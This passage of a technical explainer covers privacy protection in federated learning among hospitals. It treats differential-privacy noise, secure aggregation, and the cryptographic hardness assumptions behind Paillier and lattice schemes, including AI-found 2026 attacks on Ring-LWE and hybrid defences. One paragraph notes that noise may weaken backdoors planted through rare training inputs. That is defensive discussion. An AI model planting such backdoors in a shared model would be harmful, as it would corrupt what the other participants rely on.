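Differential privacy, which limits how much any one participant's data can affect an output, requires that for every possible set of outputs,

probability with A's data ≤ e^ε × probability without A's data

and the same with the two sides swapped. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so someone who sees the model learns very little about whether A took part. (The most common kind of noise also needs a small allowance for rare failures.)

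To hide each participant's effect on the sum of the updates, participants shorten any update that exceeds a fixed length and add random noise. This limit caps how far one participant can move the sum, and the noise must be large enough to hide a move of that size.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise each participant has to add. If the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, each of 100 participants can add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 before encrypting, since √100 × 1 = 10. Nobody sees the sum without the noise, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

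If participants did not trust the aggregation, each would have to add enough noise to hide its update on its own, as Gilbert proposes for cases where all the others may be fake. Each would then add noise of 10, and the average would have noise of 1. Lycklama and colleagues consider this much noise impractical in many situations.

The shared method is weaker against collusion, because colluders can subtract their own noise as well as their own updates. If 50 of the 100 participants collude, the remaining noise is about 7. To keep it at 10, every participant would have to add 1.4 instead of 1. Each round also reveals a little more, so the participants have to add enough noise for all of training.

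Noise may also weaken backdoors that rely on rare inputs, because it limits how well a model can memorise a few examples. Lycklama and colleagues expect this benefit but warn of a trade-off with accuracy and fairness. Noise also reduces what the model learns about legitimate rare cases, such as hospital patients with unusual diseases.

Differential privacy protects the training data but does not protect the model from theft. It limits each participant's influence so that everyone can safely see the patterns the participants share, and the model's value comes from those patterns. If the noise changes the hospitals' slope from 1.34 to 1.31, anyone who copies the model also gets 1.31, which predicts as well for them as for the hospitals.

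## The hardness assumptions under the encryption

Encrypted updates stay hidden only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because long efforts to solve them have failed, so a new algorithm can change that assessment, as one did in November 2026.

### What each technique relies on

| Technique | What has to stay hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
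|---|---|---|
| Paillier encryption | Factoring n | Breaks it |
| CKKS, BFV and BGV | Ring-LWE | No practical attack known |
| Garbled gates | Predicting a symmetric cipher's output without its key | Makes guessing the key faster |
| Oblivious transfer | Factoring, elliptic-curve or lattice problems, depending on the version | Breaks the first two kinds |
| Cancelling masks | The exchange in which each pair agrees on a secret, and the expansion of that secret | Breaks the usual exchange |
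| Secret sharing | Nothing, as long as too few holders collude | None |

Paillier's security depends on a slightly stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring, namely that nobody can tell the disguising factors, rⁿ, from other remainders modulo n². The only known way to tell them apart is to factor n.

Symmetric ciphers are the most secure of these building blocks. A quantum search could find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, notes that most people still expect AES-128, a standard cipher, to survive, because the full search would be far too large for any feasible quantum computer.

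Oblivious transfer is the weaker part of a garbled computation. In the version that uses Paillier, hospital B sends A its encrypted bit. If A keeps the message and, years later, factors B's modulus n, it can read the bit. The same break would not reveal A's input to B, because the transfer never carried any information about the label B didn't choose. OT extension swaps the roles in its few slow transfers, so a break there could give B both labels for each of its inputs and let it rerun the circuit on any inputs it liked.

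Short Paillier keys look riskier than they did a year ago. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one weakness that concerns factoring 1,024-bit RSA keys in bulk. RSA and Paillier both multiply two large primes to get n, so a method that needs only n should also work on 1,024-bit Paillier keys. The result does not concern the 2,048-bit keys in BatchCrypt's tests or the 3,072-bit keys that NCC Group recommends.

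### Opening recorded ciphertexts later

In the threshold-decryption example, hospital A sent the server the pair (4,120, 2,602). Suppose the server saves the pair and the hospitals' public key, and in 2040 somebody finds a way to compute the joint private key, 37, from the public key. The server can then decrypt the pair to get A's w, 1.6. If it also has b, it can reconstruct A's patient record.

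Splitting the key among the hospitals does not prevent this, because the attacker no longer needs help from any key holder. Changing the key in 2040 protects only later updates. A later break matters less for checks against cheating, because nobody can retroactively alter a model that the hospitals finished training in 2026.

How long the encryption has to last depends on what it hides. A company's model may be obsolete in three years, while a patient's diagnosis can stay sensitive for life. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypted it a decade from now.

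The server is an obvious concern because it receives every ciphertext. An outsider who intercepts the traffic also has to break the connection's own encryption. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network operator, is now encrypted using ML-KEM, a lattice-based standard designed to resist quantum computers. Browsers typically combine ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so an attacker has to break both.

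Secret sharing also depends on the encryption of the connections. A server that holds only the piece 71 can never work out A's value, 16, no matter what algorithms are discovered. But an eavesdropper who recorded both of A's connections and can later decrypt them gets both pieces, 71 and 45, and can recover 16.

### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. One gives a quantum algorithm for problems that include some versions of Ring-LWE. The algorithm exploits the regular structure that makes Ring-LWE efficient.

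In the miniature Ring-LWE example, hospital A's random part was 412 + 87x. Multiplying it by a key s₀ + s₁x, with x² counting as −1, gives these two coefficients:

412s₀ − 87s₁ and 87s₀ + 412s₁

With two coefficients, Ring-LWE uses each of two random numbers twice, while ordinary LWE, the unstructured version, would use four independent ones. With 8,192 coefficients, Ring-LWE uses 8,192 random numbers and ordinary LWE uses 67 million.

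Equations like these define a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the key amounts to finding an unusually short step between two points. In a module lattice, each point is described by k polynomials with n coefficients each, where k is the rank and n is the degree. The algorithm applies to power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which n is a power of two and xⁿ counts as −1. CKKS normally uses these rings too.

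Ignoring smaller factors, the running time is

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The table compares the simplest such function with an exponential one that starts at the same value.

| n | n^(log₂ n) | 2^(n/4) |
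|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 8,192 | 2¹⁶⁹ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ |
| 32,768 | 2²²⁵ | 2⁸¹⁹² |

The real algorithm is much slower than the middle column suggests because the exponent in its running time has large constants. Anthropic showed the results in advance to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, the related signature standard. Older attacks on both need less computation but are still impractical.

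Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems. Some of the other results also strengthen the theoretical basis of these systems. CIRG expects researchers to improve the new attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever apply to practical systems.

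Just before the paper's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After the release, he added the caveat that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

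### Why homomorphic encryption may be more exposed

ML-KEM and ML-DSA get some protection from their high rank, which homomorphic schemes mostly lack. Both standards keep n at 256 and add polynomials to increase security. CKKS, BFV and BGV usually use a single polynomial with thousands of coefficients as the key, and the new algorithm's advantage grows with the number of coefficients.

| | ML-KEM | CKKS, BFV and BGV |
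|---|---|---|
| Coefficients in each polynomial | 256 | Typically 8,192 to 65,536 |
| Polynomials in the key | 2 to 4 | Usually 1 |
| Modulus | 3,329 | From about 2¹²⁰ to 2¹⁰²⁴ or so |

Judging from the formula, homomorphic schemes are more exposed, but CIRG estimated costs only for the standards, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for homomorphic parameters.

The new attack still needs a great deal of computation, even as its advantage over older attacks grows, and the amount rises with n. If the constants stayed the same, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations at n = 256 would become about 2²⁶⁴⁰ at n = 8,192, because (log₂ n)² goes from 64 to 169. The lower rank should reduce the number of operations, perhaps by a lot.

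The more likely harm is that doubling n would restore less security. Designers double n because a scheme that allows more multiplications needs a larger modulus, which makes Ring-LWE easier to solve. Against older attacks, doubling n at the same modulus roughly doubles the exponent of the work required, but in the middle column of the earlier table, going from 8,192 to 16,384 would raise that exponent only from 169 to 196.

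The modulus and the noise also complicate the comparison. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) warns that they and the rank have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds. He also says the speedup is for extremely large degrees, much larger than the 256 to 1,024 in the standards. Whether a degree of 65,536 is large enough remains open.

The large gap between modulus and noise in homomorphic encryption probably helps an attacker. Smart estimates that the noise protecting the key can have a standard deviation near 2 in both BGV and ML-KEM, but BGV's modulus may be 2¹⁰²⁴, compared with 3,329 for ML-KEM. Homomorphic schemes need this gap to leave room for noise to grow.

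Homomorphic schemes have appeared to be the first at risk before. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for LWE that required a large modulus relative to the noise. Smart calculated that the schemes behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA did not meet this condition, while BGV met it easily, with a modulus of about n⁶⁸ where roughly n^2.6 would be enough. On a closer reading, he found that the attack might need hundreds of millions of equations even against BGV. Chen's algorithm then turned out to contain an error. Anthropic's algorithm is different, so the episode shows only that an attack can apply to homomorphic encryption without applying to the standardized schemes.

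Homomorphic encryption also lacks a second layer of protection. One of Aaronson's reasons for calm is that systems based on structured lattices apparently do not protect traffic on their own; browsers, for example, pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm. But if CKKS were broken, a server that adds CKKS ciphertexts could read the updates.

None of this is a reason to return to Paillier, because a quantum computer big enough to run the new algorithm could factor Paillier's n far more easily.

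### Attacks that need no quantum computer

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and the refutation has led to new attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers. CIRG calls them slightly subexponential and treats them as separate from Anthropic's result.

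*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives an attack on Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones and noise within a known range. An equation that holds modulo a large number also holds modulo any of its divisors, so the attacker can keep only the last few digits of each number. For example, 4,120 × 37 and 20 × 37 both end in 40. If the modulus is a power of two, the last few binary digits are enough to identify the key, so even a huge modulus gives no protection. The attacker then turns these shorter equations into a logic problem for the new solver.

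For a fixed range of noise, the exponent of the running time grows like n/√(log n) instead of n. The divisor √(log₂ n) is 3.9 at n = 32,768 and 4.0 at n = 65,536, so doubling n still almost doubles the exponent. The solver is faster than simpler methods only on extremely large problems, and the note gives no realistic size at which this would happen. For now the solver is much less worrying than the quantum algorithm, though it would matter sooner if someone made it practical.

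On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about other discoveries, still secret, that had led the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, and that there was still no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use. Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries concern weaknesses in factoring, lattices or something else, so they do not help a hospital choose between Paillier and CKKS. They are still a reason to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace.

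### Giving up the structure

Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on ordinary LWE, which has less structure to exploit but needs larger keys. This looks practical for encrypted aggregation. With 8,192 coefficients and a 120-bit modulus, as before, a participant can still send 8,192 random numbers and 8,192 masked ones, so a ciphertext stays at 246 kB. The private key becomes a table of 67 million numbers, with one column for each masked number. The public key becomes two such tables and grows from 246 kB to about 2 GB. Encryption takes about 134 million multiplications instead of a few hundred thousand.

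Those figures are on the high side, because a scheme that only adds can use a smaller modulus and fewer coefficients. Hospitals could download such a key once and keep it, but that would be difficult for phones.

Switching to ordinary LWE would hurt training under encryption far more. Multiplying two Ring-LWE ciphertexts produces one extra term, in s², where s is the secret key. With ordinary LWE, the product has a term for every pair of numbers in a column of the key, about 34 million in all. Handling these terms as Ring-LWE schemes do would take an evaluation key of at least 4 TB for a single column. CKKS also depends on the ring to pack many values into one ciphertext.

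CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For sums, participants can build a hybrid from secret sharing. Hospital A splits its 16 into 71 and 45 modulo 100, then encrypts 71 with a Ring-LWE scheme and 45 with an ordinary LWE scheme. The other hospitals do the same with their values. The server adds each set separately. The key holders decrypt the totals, 199 and 143, and add them to get 342, which reduces modulo 100 to the correct sum, 42. An attacker who breaks only one scheme gets pieces that look random.

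Replacing the ordinary LWE scheme with Paillier would make the public key smaller, but a quantum computer might eventually decrypt both halves. The method also requires two encryptions of every weight and works only for addition. Multiplying two split numbers would mean multiplying pieces encrypted under different schemes, so the method cannot protect a model that stays encrypted during training.
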